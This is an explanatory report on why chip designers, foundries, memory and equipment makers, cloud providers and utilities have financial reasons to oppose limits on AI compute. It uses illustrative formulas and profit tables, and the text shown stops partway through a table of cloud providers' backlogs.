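# Chipmakers, cloud providers and electric utilities as opponents of limits on AI compute

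## Compute limits and the firms that sell compute

Compute suppliers are firms whose income depends mainly on how much computing power the AI industry buys, houses and runs. They include chip designers such as NVIDIA, the factories and memory makers they rely on, cloud companies that rent out chips, and companies that sell electricity to data centres. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips. Researchers and campaigners have proposed going further by limiting how much computing power AI developers may use. Either kind of limit could reduce these suppliers' sales, regardless of which developer leads in AI.

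### Compute, training and inference

Compute means computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures hardware speed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) equates 5,000 trillion FLOP/s with five H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, so one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, a number that recurs in AI policy. A hundred thousand chips would need about twelve days if they all ran at full speed, though in practice they don't.

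Training builds a model by adjusting it as a computer processes large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model for users. One training run takes far more compute than one answer to a user, but a model gives many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took most AI compute, counting services such as search and translation. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) describes inference as having only now overtaken training. One developer, OpenAI, divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rule that applies only to training may therefore leave half or more of the demand for chips unaffected.

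### From chip design to power bill

NVIDIA designs its chips and pays foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs, to produce them. In its annual filing to US regulators, NVIDIA names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung as its foundries. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble and test its products. When demand is growing, it may place orders it cannot cancel or pay deposits to secure supply. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

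Server makers and distributors buy many of the chips, build them into racks and sell them to cloud providers. The largest providers are the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

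Their best-known customers are the frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. The data-centre operator uses such revenue to pay for the chips, and to pay an electricity company for as long as the chips run. The chips in Epoch's sales database would together draw over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

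Google departs from this route by designing its own chips, called TPUs, which make up most of its fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the fleet has the computing power of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

Only a few firms operate at each step of the compute supply chain. Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the market for data-centre GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) at over 90%, and they give this concentration as one reason governments could regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms. A regulator would have to watch only a handful of companies, and those companies would bear much of the cost of regulation.

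### Five kinds of limit

A compute limit is any rule that restricts how much AI compute a firm may sell, build, power or use. The five kinds below apply at different points in the supply chain.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Export quota | The number of chips that buyers in a given country may import | Sales at home and to exempt countries |
| Ceiling on a training run | The FLOP that go into any one model | Inference, and any number of smaller runs |
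| Growth cap | The yearly increase in some measure of compute | The compute already in place, and growth up to the permitted rate |
| Ban on data-centre construction | New buildings in one town, state or country | Building elsewhere, and better chips in existing buildings |
| Limit on grid connection | How much power a new data centre may draw from the grid, or from what date | On-site generators, and chips that do more per watt |

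The main example of an export quota is the US diffusion rule of January 2025, which the next administration withdrew that May. An export quota governs where chips go. If domestic buyers would take every chip that TSMC can make, NVIDIA may lose few sales under a quota in the short run, but it loses customers abroad whom a competitor can then win.

Most ceilings on training runs have only been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them give numerical thresholds, between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, above which training runs would be prohibited. Three of these four also set a lower threshold, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. Two would also prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly equivalent to 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. The main provision of a similar draft treaty, *An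 international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is a ban on training above a set amount of compute.

A threshold that triggers reporting or extra scrutiny, without capping compute, costs a chip designer almost nothing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told US developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations but left them free to carry out those runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny and says regulators should raise it over time so that it covers only a few systems.

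Construction bans and grid limits restrict compute without requiring a count of FLOP, because chips need a building and a power supply. NVIDIA itself tells shareholders that energy limits the amount of intelligence a system can produce. These measures are also imprecise, since the same building may hold chips for training, inference or ordinary web services. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists data-centre moratoriums (temporary bans on building) among the commonly discussed tools whose downsides make them unattractive on their own.

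### The growth cap

A growth cap lets compute rise each year by no more than a fixed factor:

C(t) ≤ C(0) × (1+g)^t

A cap on compute growth can be written as C(t) ≤ C(0)(1 + g)^t, where C(0) is the amount of compute when the cap begins, C(t) is the amount t years later, and g is the permitted yearly growth. If g = 0.5, compute can grow by half each year and reach about 7.6 times its starting level after five years. No government appears to have enacted such a cap.

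An early proposal, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, applies the formula to the largest training run, starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten, so the permitted run grows by about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58, or g ≈ 0.58) and a hundredfold each decade. The starting level, C(0), can matter as much as g. In the discussion under the proposal, one participant pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 had already exceeded the limit, so the target would act as a moratorium until 2029. Another thought that developers without a model of that size would never accept a ceiling below it.

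For comparison, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 a year over the past decade, which corresponds to a g between 3 and 4.

The formula does not specify what C measures, which matters a great deal to suppliers. If C is the compute used in the largest training run, the cap would not cover inference or the many smaller experiments that precede a final run, and suppliers could keep selling chips for both. Epoch AI estimates that those experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

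C could instead be the total compute of one firm. The rule must then specify whether it counts the chips the firm owns or the chips it uses, because a count of owned chips would miss nearly all the chips OpenAI uses. Even a strict count of use would let suppliers look for more customers. A narrower variant in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* would cap only the compute a company uses for research and development, tax it progressively below the cap, and add a ceiling on single training runs as a backstop.

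The cap covers a supplier's whole market in a country, or in the world, only when C is the total for that country or for the world. Chipmakers would lose sales quickly under such a cap, because they earn from additions to the stock of chips and are paid only once for each chip. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, and that the stock had tripled within the year. If the stock would otherwise keep tripling each year and a worldwide cap allowed it only to double, additions would be equivalent to 20 million H100s instead of 40 million in the first year, and 80 million instead of 360 million in the third. These figures ignore price changes and the retirement of old chips. An electricity company would fare better under the same cap, because it is paid for as long as a chip keeps running.

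### Suppliers and laboratories

A frontier laboratory cares about its position relative to rivals. Suppose a cap limited the growth of every laboratory's total compute to the same rate, g. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's laboratory, about 0.62 million. If both then grew at the permitted maximum, OpenAI would keep its lead of nearly three to one for as long as the cap lasted, which OpenAI might tolerate but SpaceXAI presumably would not.

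A supplier of compute has little reason to care which AI lab is ahead, but a limit on compute reduces its sales whichever lab leads. In reporting its results for the second quarter of fiscal 2027, NVIDIA (2026) contrasted the previous year, when a single laboratory had driven the buildout, with the present "golden age of new AI labs and startups". Freely available models also benefit NVIDIA, because everyone who runs one needs chips.

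Some proposals would slow AI laboratories while preserving most of their suppliers' business. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring each frontier AI company to spend at least about 70% of its compute on serving outside customers. The chips would stay in use and the companies would keep earning revenue, but research on new models would slow. Chip designers would have much less reason to object to this rule than to a cap on a country's total compute, though they might still worry that weaker new models would attract fewer customers later.

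AI laboratories also want large volumes of compute, so they differ from the firms that sell it only in degree. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and it cannot serve customers without chips. A laboratory seems likely to accept a limit more readily if the limit also binds its rivals and does not restrict inference.

Suppliers also have many other customers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to uses such as the recommender systems that choose posts and adverts. Epoch AI expects the frontier developers' share to grow, which would make any rule on frontier AI affect suppliers' business more.

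Microsoft, Google and Amazon both sell compute and use it to develop AI. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, observe that many prominent AI companies either are hyperscalers or have partnerships with one, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic has with Amazon and Google. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside firms, including Anthropic, and serves Google's own models to companies. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, competes with Anthropic. It is less clear how much compute Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, and Epoch AI's analyst admits to not knowing. All three companies also design AI chips, so NVIDIA lists them as competitors even though it sells to them.

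### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few firms with much at stake organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. A campaign that defeats a rule benefits everyone the rule would have hurt, including those who contributed nothing. Each is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which Olson called free riding, and the temptation grows with the size of the group.

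In a hypothetical case, a limit would cost one firm $10 billion and spare each of 300 million citizens a harm worth $100. The public would have $30 billion at stake, three times as much as the firm. Suppose either side could run a $10 million campaign that shifts the odds by one percentage point. That shift would be worth $100 million to the firm, so it would pay for the campaign on its own, but only $1 to each citizen, which is hardly enough to justify writing a letter.

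NVIDIA has such a large share of its market that it would collect much of the benefit from defeating a limit on chips, so it has reason to pay to oppose one even if smaller suppliers contribute nothing.

Olson's argument is about which groups organise, and a group that organises can still lose. Firms may face organised opponents. The neighbours of a planned data centre, for example, are also few and have much at stake, so by the same reasoning they should organise too. Officials may also keep a policy for national security reasons, however hard firms lobby against it. NVIDIA had a strong incentive to fight the US controls on exports to China, yet at the end of its fiscal year 2026 it still described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre chips, though by then the Chinese government was also discouraging purchases.

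## How chipmakers earn from growth in compute

Chipmakers are paid once for each chip, so their yearly revenue depends on how many chips buyers add or replace. A simple formula shows how much of that revenue a growth cap would remove.

### Purchases and growth

Suppose the AI chips installed at the start of a year have a total computing power of K. During the year the stock grows by a fraction g, and owners retire a fraction d of what they started with. Buyers must then purchase gK to enlarge the stock and dK to replace the retired chips:

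purchases = (g + d)K

Suppose 20% of the stock of compute is retired and replaced each year. If the stock would otherwise double in a year, buyers would purchase chips equal to 120% of the starting stock. If a cap holds growth to 50%, they would purchase only 70%, so chipmakers would lose 42% of their sales even though the stock still grows by half. An electricity company would have 25% less compute to power at the end of the year, because the stock would be 1.5 times its starting size instead of double.

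These numbers are illustrative. When the stock of chips doubles every year, most chips are new, so the real retirement rate d may be well below 20%, which would make chipmakers depend even more on growth. With no retirements, the same cap would cut purchases by 50%.

The 42% loss is measured against what chipmakers would have sold without the cap. Their sales would still rise from the year before. In that year the stock was half as large, and doubling it took purchases of 0.6K. Under the cap, purchases rise to 0.7K and then grow by 50% a year. Sales fall below the previous year's only if the cap limits growth in the stock to less than 40%. A complete freeze leaves only replacements, 0.2K, which is a third of the previous year's sales.

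### NVIDIA's sales

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, up 71% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). All other data-centre buyers, including neoclouds, industrial companies and governments' AI projects, spent $47.5 billion, up 195%.

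NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, was 74.8%. Its other running costs were small, at $9.2 billion for the quarter, because the company owns no chip factories. That left $77.5 billion in operating income.

If the 42% cut from the example applied to those data-centre sales, NVIDIA would lose about $45 billion of revenue in such a quarter. Its operating income would drop to roughly $44 billion if it could cancel the components for the unsold chips, or to about $33 billion if it had to pay for them anyway. Both figures assume that data-centre products earn the company's average margin. NVIDIA would remain one of the most profitable companies in the world, but it would lose growth that its shareholders already count on.

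NVIDIA's shareholders came to count on faster growth within a few months. Kyal (2026) reports in *Nvidia postQ* that, before the company's August 2026 results, analysts expected revenue to grow by 44% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. NVIDIA then forecast about 70%. It raised this to 75% in November, Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. A cap that held revenue growth to 50% would have allowed more growth than analysts expected in July, but far less than NVIDIA forecast in November.

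A cap applied to each firm separately would cut neoclouds' purchases by a larger percentage than those of hyperscalers, which already own large fleets. NVIDIA expects its neocloud partners to grow from about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later, a g of about 167% (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). With the same d of 20%, a 50% cap on each firm's growth would cut neoclouds' purchases by more than 60%, compared with 42% for a buyer that would otherwise have doubled its fleet. Neoclouds are also the customers least able to replace NVIDIA, because unlike hyperscalers they generally don't design their own chips.

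### Operations or gigawatts

NVIDIA's loss would also depend on the unit a cap uses to measure compute. Its potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre has risen from about $18 billion with its Hopper chips to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026. Jensen Huang, who was chief executive until November 2026, told analysts that he would ideally like to fit a trillion dollars of compute into one gigawatt.

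A limit on power would leave that strategy intact, because a data-centre owner who may not draw more electricity can still replace old chips with better ones. Each gigawatt of Vera Rubin that replaces a gigawatt of Hopper is a $40 billion sale. The limit might even lead owners to retire chips sooner, which would raise d. NVIDIA has said it expects a planned campus in Ohio to go through several generations of chips over 20 years.

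A cap on operations would be harder on NVIDIA, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell, but that figure measures the output of AI models, and the gain in operations per megawatt is probably much smaller. Vera Rubin brings in 1.6 times as much revenue per gigawatt as Blackwell. If a new generation matched that revenue gain and performed only three times as many operations per watt, revenue per permitted operation would fall by almost half unless NVIDIA raised its prices.

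NVIDIA has started to earn from the use of chips as well as their sale. Under agreements with some neoclouds, it guarantees them a minimum revenue on part of their capacity and takes a share of the rental income above that floor. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, described this to analysts as getting paid twice, first for "a onetime equipment purchase". By October these agreements totaled $32 billion. They make NVIDIA slightly less dependent on growth, since a cap on compute that made chips scarce could raise rents. But the sum is small compared with its hardware sales, and NVIDIA has to pay if rents fall short.

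### Supply commitments

NVIDIA signs contracts years ahead for the components and factory capacity it needs to deliver the growth it forecasts. These supply commitments stood at $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to company commentary that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. They rose to $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Most of the recent increase is for memory.

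Tom's Hardware gives the years in which the payments fall due, which allows a rough comparison with what NVIDIA would need under a cap. NVIDIA's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion if the last quarter brings the $130 billion it expects. Growth of 75% would then bring revenue to about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. At the forecast gross margin of 72 to 73%, the goods sold would cost NVIDIA around $204 billion, close to the $203 billion of purchases it has committed to. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the parts will go into the following year's products and the cost of goods includes more than parts. Still, the orders leave little room for a year of slower growth.

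The table assumes that a cap starts with fiscal 2028, that sales in fiscal 2027 correspond to the 0.6K in the example, and that prices and margins do not change.

| Fiscal year | Committed purchases | Components needed if compute may grow 50% a year | Components needed if compute may not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $69 billion | Before the cap | Before the cap |
| 2028 | $203 billion | $136 billion | $39 billion |
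| 2029 | $92 billion | $204 billion | $39 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion | $306 billion in 2030 | $39 billion a year |

Under the 50% cap, NVIDIA would buy about $67 billion more in components than it needed in the first year, which is less than its operating income for one quarter. It could use up the excess in the second year if memory bought for one generation of chips still suits the next. Under a freeze, the commitments from fiscal 2028 onwards would cover more than eight years of sales, and much of the stock would become obsolete before NVIDIA could sell it. Supply commitments therefore give NVIDIA a moderate reason to oppose a gradual cap and a very strong reason to oppose a sudden freeze.

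This happened to NVIDIA on a small scale in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for selling its H20 chip to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it no longer needed. Its management still lists surplus inventory and purchase obligations among its risks, according to Hudson Labs' summary of a later quarterly filing. NVIDIA might renegotiate part of the $390 billion, because its suppliers would want to keep it as a customer, but they would probably ask for something in return.

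Huang reportedly worried about the size of these orders because large cloud companies were moving to other chips. He raised the matter with senior executives in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal. A cap on compute would also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

NVIDIA's exposure also includes agreements to rent cloud services and data centres, which rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the same quarter, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). It has also guaranteed up to $118 billion in payments by other companies. Up to $105 billion of this backs OpenAI's 20-year leases at the Ohio campus, which has nine buildings and about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. Each guarantee takes effect only when a building is ready for service,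 starting in fiscal 2029, and NVIDIA has so far paid nothing under them.

NVIDIA could suffer these losses together. If a cap prevented OpenAI from filling the buildings with chips, NVIDIA would lose the sales, and OpenAI would have less income to pay the rent that NVIDIA guarantees. NVIDIA has also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories, and it expects the laboratories it supports financially to account for about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. A limit that hurt those laboratories would also hurt NVIDIA, both as their supplier and as a shareholder.

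### Foundries and the cost of idle capacity

TSMC makes most of its money from processing wafers, the discs of silicon on which a foundry produces many chips at once. Unlike NVIDIA, it must build and equip factories before it can sell anything, and most of the cost stays the same however many wafers it processes.

A hypothetical factory can process 400,000 wafers a year and sells each for $20,000. Materials and other costs that vary with output come to $5,000 a wafer. The building, machines and permanent staff cost $4 billion a year, whatever the output. At full capacity the factory takes in $8 billion, spends $6 billion and earns $2 billion. At 60% of capacity it takes in $4.8 billion and spends $5.2 billion, so it loses $400 million. It breaks even at about two-thirds of capacity. Because so much of a factory's cost is fixed, a fall in orders that NVIDIA could absorb might push a factory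 into loss.

TSMC is partly protected against a drop in AI chip orders because it also makes processors for phones, PCs and other devices, and can move some production lines from one customer's chips to another's. Capacity built specially for AI chips is harder to reuse, especially advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. TSMC also does not depend on NVIDIA alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, believes that other customers could account for over 70% of TSMC's capacity in 2028. But many of those customers are ordering AI chips as well, so a cap on all AI compute would reduce their orders too.

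NVIDIA's supply commitments shift some of the risk from chip factories to NVIDIA. If demand disappears, a foundry with a firm contract can still require NVIDIA to pay. This protection is strongest through fiscal 2028 and then shrinks quickly, while a factory needs many more years to earn back its cost. Tom's Hardware suggests that suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea may invest less without assurances like those Huang used to give them. If so, a credible plan to cap compute could slow factory construction well before the cap took effect.

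### Memory makers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. NVIDIA's commitments, mainly for memory, rose by $160 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and by another $111 billion in the next quarter, again mainly for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) mentions a supply pact with SK Hynix as part of the first increase.

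Growth in AI compute affects memory makers through both sales volume and price, because memory prices move much more than a foundry's do. In August 2026 Kress described memory pricing as extreme, expected prices to rise further, and attributed the scarcity largely to the AI buildout. If she is right, a cap on AI compute would reduce the number of memory chips AI companies buy and lower the price of the memory everyone else buys. Memory makers could divert production to phones and PCs, but they would be adding supply to those markets just as the shortage ended.

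In the same shortage, NVIDIA's large orders may get it a lower price for memory. According to SemiAnalysis figures reported by Tom's Hardware, SK Hynix may charge NVIDIA $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10. At those prices, 100 gigabytes would cost NVIDIA about $2,400 to $2,640 and a competitor such as AMD about $2,960 to $3,280, a discount of nearly a fifth for NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis also believes that NVIDIA informally gives SK Hynix's parent group preferential access to its chips, which would make up for some of the discount.

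Investors also treat memory makers as beneficiaries of AI spending. After NVIDIA's August results, Micron's shares rose by 3.2% in overnight trading and SK Hynix's US-listed shares by 4%, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, SKHY*. One evening's trading is weak evidence of how much these companies depend on AI. But even after that month's gains, Micron's shares were about 24% below their June peak during a severe memory shortage, so investors evidently think that whether memory prices stay high depends on demand.

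### Equipment makers

ASML and other makers of chip factory equipment sell to foundries. A foundry buys new machines when it needs to produce more chips a year than before, so its demand for machines depends on how fast chip sales grow. Chip sales in turn depend on how fast the stock of compute grows.

In the example, chipmakers sold 0.6K last year and would sell 1.2K this year without the cap, so they would need new factory capacity for 0.6K. Under the 50% cap, they sell 0.7K and need new capacity for only 0.1K.

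| In the first year | Stock doubles | Stock grows by half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use at the end of the year | 2K | 1.5K | −25% |
| Chips sold during the year | 1.2K | 0.7K | −42% |
| New factory capacity needed | 0.6K | 0.1K | −83% |

Economists call this effect the accelerator. If the cap permitted growth of only 40%, chipmakers would sell as much as the year before and need no new capacity.

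The real effect on ASML would be milder, because factories also buy machines to replace old ones and to move to finer production methods, and AI chips are only part of what they make. The industry is also short of capacity now, so a foundry might still take its new machines to catch up with existing orders. In the second year of the cap, chip sales would rise from 0.7K to 1.05K, and orders for machines would recover but stay more than two-thirds below their level without a cap. At least in the first years, ASML might therefore lose more than NVIDIA in proportion to its AI business, though NVIDIA would lose far more in dollars.

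### AMD and Broadcom

AMD sells data-centre GPUs in competition with NVIDIA, and Broadcom helps large customers such as Google develop their own chips. The purchases formula applies to both, but a smaller supplier, unlike NVIDIA, can keep its sales constant in a shrinking market by gaining share. If a cap shrinks the market from 1.2K to 0.7K, a company with a 10% share can do this by raising its share to about 17%. A company with an 80% share would need 137%, which is impossible.

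A cap on compute might help AMD, the smaller supplier, raise its market share. Tom's Hardware argues that NVIDIA's advance orders effectively keep competitors from getting enough production capacity. Under a tight cap, memory and packaging would no longer be scarce, so AMD could buy what it needed. NVIDIA would still hold costly contracts for components that had become easy to get.

NVIDIA's customers are looking for alternatives to its chips. In August an analyst pointed out to Huang that OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own. Huang replied that most such chips suit one cloud or one service, while NVIDIA's chips run every kind of model in every cloud. In November another analyst asked whether NVIDIA would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, and Kress avoided a direct answer.

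AMD and Broadcom would still probably prefer a growing market to a larger share of a capped one. In the example, a company that kept its 10% share without the cap would double its sales in a year. To reach the same sales under the cap, it would have to raise its share to 17% and keep its competitors from responding.

### Whether shortages protect chipmakers

Chipmakers cannot meet current demand, which suggests that a cap might cost them little. Their sales growth is limited by customer demand, by the supply of memory, factories and power, and by any legal cap. The cap has no immediate effect on sales if demand or supply already keeps growth below it.

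In August 2026, forecasts from NVIDIA's customers implied that its revenue would double in the following year, but NVIDIA expected to grow by about 70%. It thought supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. In November, it raised its growth forecast to 75% because it had found more manufacturing capacity and demand had strengthened. A cap that allowed its sales to grow by 80% would not have cost it any revenue that year.

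Kress used the same reasoning when the US Commerce Department issued new export controls in the week of the November results. "With demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong", she told analysts, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. When export controls stop NVIDIA from selling a chip in one country, it can sell the chip to a waiting customer in another, but a cap on the world's total compute would leave no such customer.

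The shortage reduces the loss from a tighter cap but does not remove it. Suppose supply limits would hold the stock's growth to 75%. With d at 20%, buyers would purchase 0.95K without a cap and 0.7K under the 50% cap. Chipmakers would lose 26% of their sales, compared with 42% if they could have met all the demand. The 75% is NVIDIA's revenue forecast, and compute can grow faster than revenue because newer chips do more per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which suggests that a 75% cap on FLOP growth might already be quite tight.

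Higher prices could make up for part of the loss. To earn the same revenue from 0.7K as from 0.95K, chipmakers would have to raise prices by 36%. If production costs a quarter of the old price, an increase of about 27% would keep gross profit the same, because they would also make fewer chips. Buyers might well accept such increases. Huang told analysts that he had heard of customers recovering their investment in NVIDIA's systems in less than a year, though he gave no evidence and had an obvious interest in the claim.

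Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that NVIDIA's customers have been notified of price increases for AI servers, in some cases above 15%, and links the increases to the cost of memory. Yet NVIDIA expected its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71 and 72% before partly recovering, because it was honouring prices it had agreed earlier while memory became more expensive. Memory was the scarcest component, so memory makers could raise their prices at NVIDIA's expense.

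Under a cap, permits to run more compute would be scarce instead of components, so memory makers would lose their present advantage. Chipmakers would compete to fill a fixed allowance, which would hold their prices down unless one of them, possibly NVIDIA, had a clearly better chip. The rest of the gain from scarcity would go to the permit holders, and who they were would depend on how a government allocated the permits.

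NVIDIA's conduct suggests that it would rather sell more chips than sell fewer at higher prices. It committed $390 billion to expanding its supply, and Kress said that it might pay suppliers in advance so that they could build capacity sooner. But the orders also keep components from competitors, so they don't clearly show what NVIDIA would want if every chipmaker faced the same limit.

A loose cap on growth in compute also tends to become restrictive as supply expands. Chipmakers and memory makers are building capacity to end the shortage, and IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* lists new agreements for substrates (the base layers on which chips sit) and packaging. If the growth that supply allows rises from 75% to 100%, an 80% cap that previously had no effect starts to reduce sales. Companies that sign purchase contracts to the end of the decade therefore have reason to oppose a cap even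 if it would not affect them for several years.

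## How cloud providers earn from compute, and why their interests are mixed

A cloud provider buys chips and rents them out for years. A growth cap would stop it from adding as much capacity as it wants, and it would lose future business. But the cap would also make the chips it already owns scarcer, so it could charge more to rent them. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much the provider has already spent, borrowed or promised for capacity it cannot yet use.

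### From loan to rent

Suppose a cloud company borrows $1.2 billion at 8% interest. It spends $1 billion on chips and networking equipment and $200 million on a building. If it rents out all its chips, it takes in $450 million a year.

Chips and buildings lose value with age, so the company spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. If the chips last five years and the building 20, it writes off $210 million a year. Interest comes to $96 million in the first year. Staff and other fixed running costs are $20 million, and electricity costs up to $40 million, depending on how many chips are in use.

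| Share of capacity rented | Rent | Running costs | Depreciation and interest | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $450 million | $60 million | $306 million | $84 million |
| 90% | $405 million | $56 million | $306 million | $43 million |
| 80% | $360 million | $52 million | $306 million | $2 million |
| 60% | $270 million | $44 million | $306 million | −$80 million |

The company breaks even when it rents out about 80% of its capacity. If it loses customers for a tenth of its chips, its profit falls by half, because nearly all its costs stay the same.

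If demand weakened, the company would lower its rents before switching off any chips. Electricity costs less than a tenth of the full rent, so even a heavily discounted rent would more than cover it. A law that forbids running the chips takes away that option.

The neocloud CoreWeave has similar costs. CoreWeave (2026) reports revenue of $3.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The gap between its adjusted profits before and after depreciation implies depreciation of about $1.9 billion, or half of revenue. Interest took another $846 million, leaving a net loss of $709 million. The short seller Jim Chanos puts its yearly pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2 to 3%, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). CoreWeave's interest works out at about 7% of its debt. Chanos profits if the shares fall, and any such estimate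 looks worse for a company that has paid for many buildings it isn't using yet. Even so, CoreWeave clearly can't afford to leave many chips idle.

A cloud provider's earnings depend as much on how long its chips stay useful as on how many it rents out. Oracle's experience suggests that chips can outlast the five or six years over which they are usually depreciated. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle renewed or resold all its expiring GPU contracts at prices 20% above the original ones, according to 龙's report on the company's call with analysts, *甲骨文电话会*. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old, and Oracle had 97.9% of its GPUs in use. A cap on new chips would probably keep old ones in service even longer.

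### Limits before and after construction

Suppose the company plans a second data centre identical to the first, and a new law forbids it to run more chips than it already runs. Its loss depends on when it learns of the law.

| When the limit arrives | Already spent on the second centre | Yearly result of the second centre | Yearly result of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.2 billion | $84 million | $168 million |
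| Before construction | Nothing | Nothing | $84 million |
| After the building, before the chips | $200 million | −$26 million | $58 million |
| After the chips | $1.2 billion | −$326 million | −$242 million |

With enough warning of the limit, the company gives up $84 million a year in profit but avoids spending $1.2 billion. If the limit takes effect after the chips have arrived, the company still has to pay interest and fixed running costs, and the chips age without bringing in revenue. It could reduce the loss by selling them to a firm that is still allowed to run more, or by using them to replace its own older chips.

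The company might earn more under a limit announced in advance if it could raise rents at the first data centre by more than about 19%, the increase needed to replace the profit it had expected from the second. Rents have recently risen by more than that without a limit. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter. Rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30 to 50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

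But a provider can't raise the rent on chips that a customer has already booked at a fixed price. If contracts covered 90% of the first data centre, rents on the remaining 10% would have to nearly triple to make up for the cancelled project. The provider would therefore benefit from scarcity only gradually, as old contracts ran out.

### Spending, backlog and debt

A provider's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. The table compares it with the latest quarter's annualized revenue. A high ratio suggests that the provider must build much more capacity before it can deliver what it has sold.

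The Microsoft figures come from the company's *FY27 Q1* and Martin (2026), *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. The Amazon figures come from D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) covers Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Oracle (2026) reports its own backlog.

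| Provider | Capital spending planned for the year | Backlog | Backlog in years of current revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $677 billion | 2.6 |
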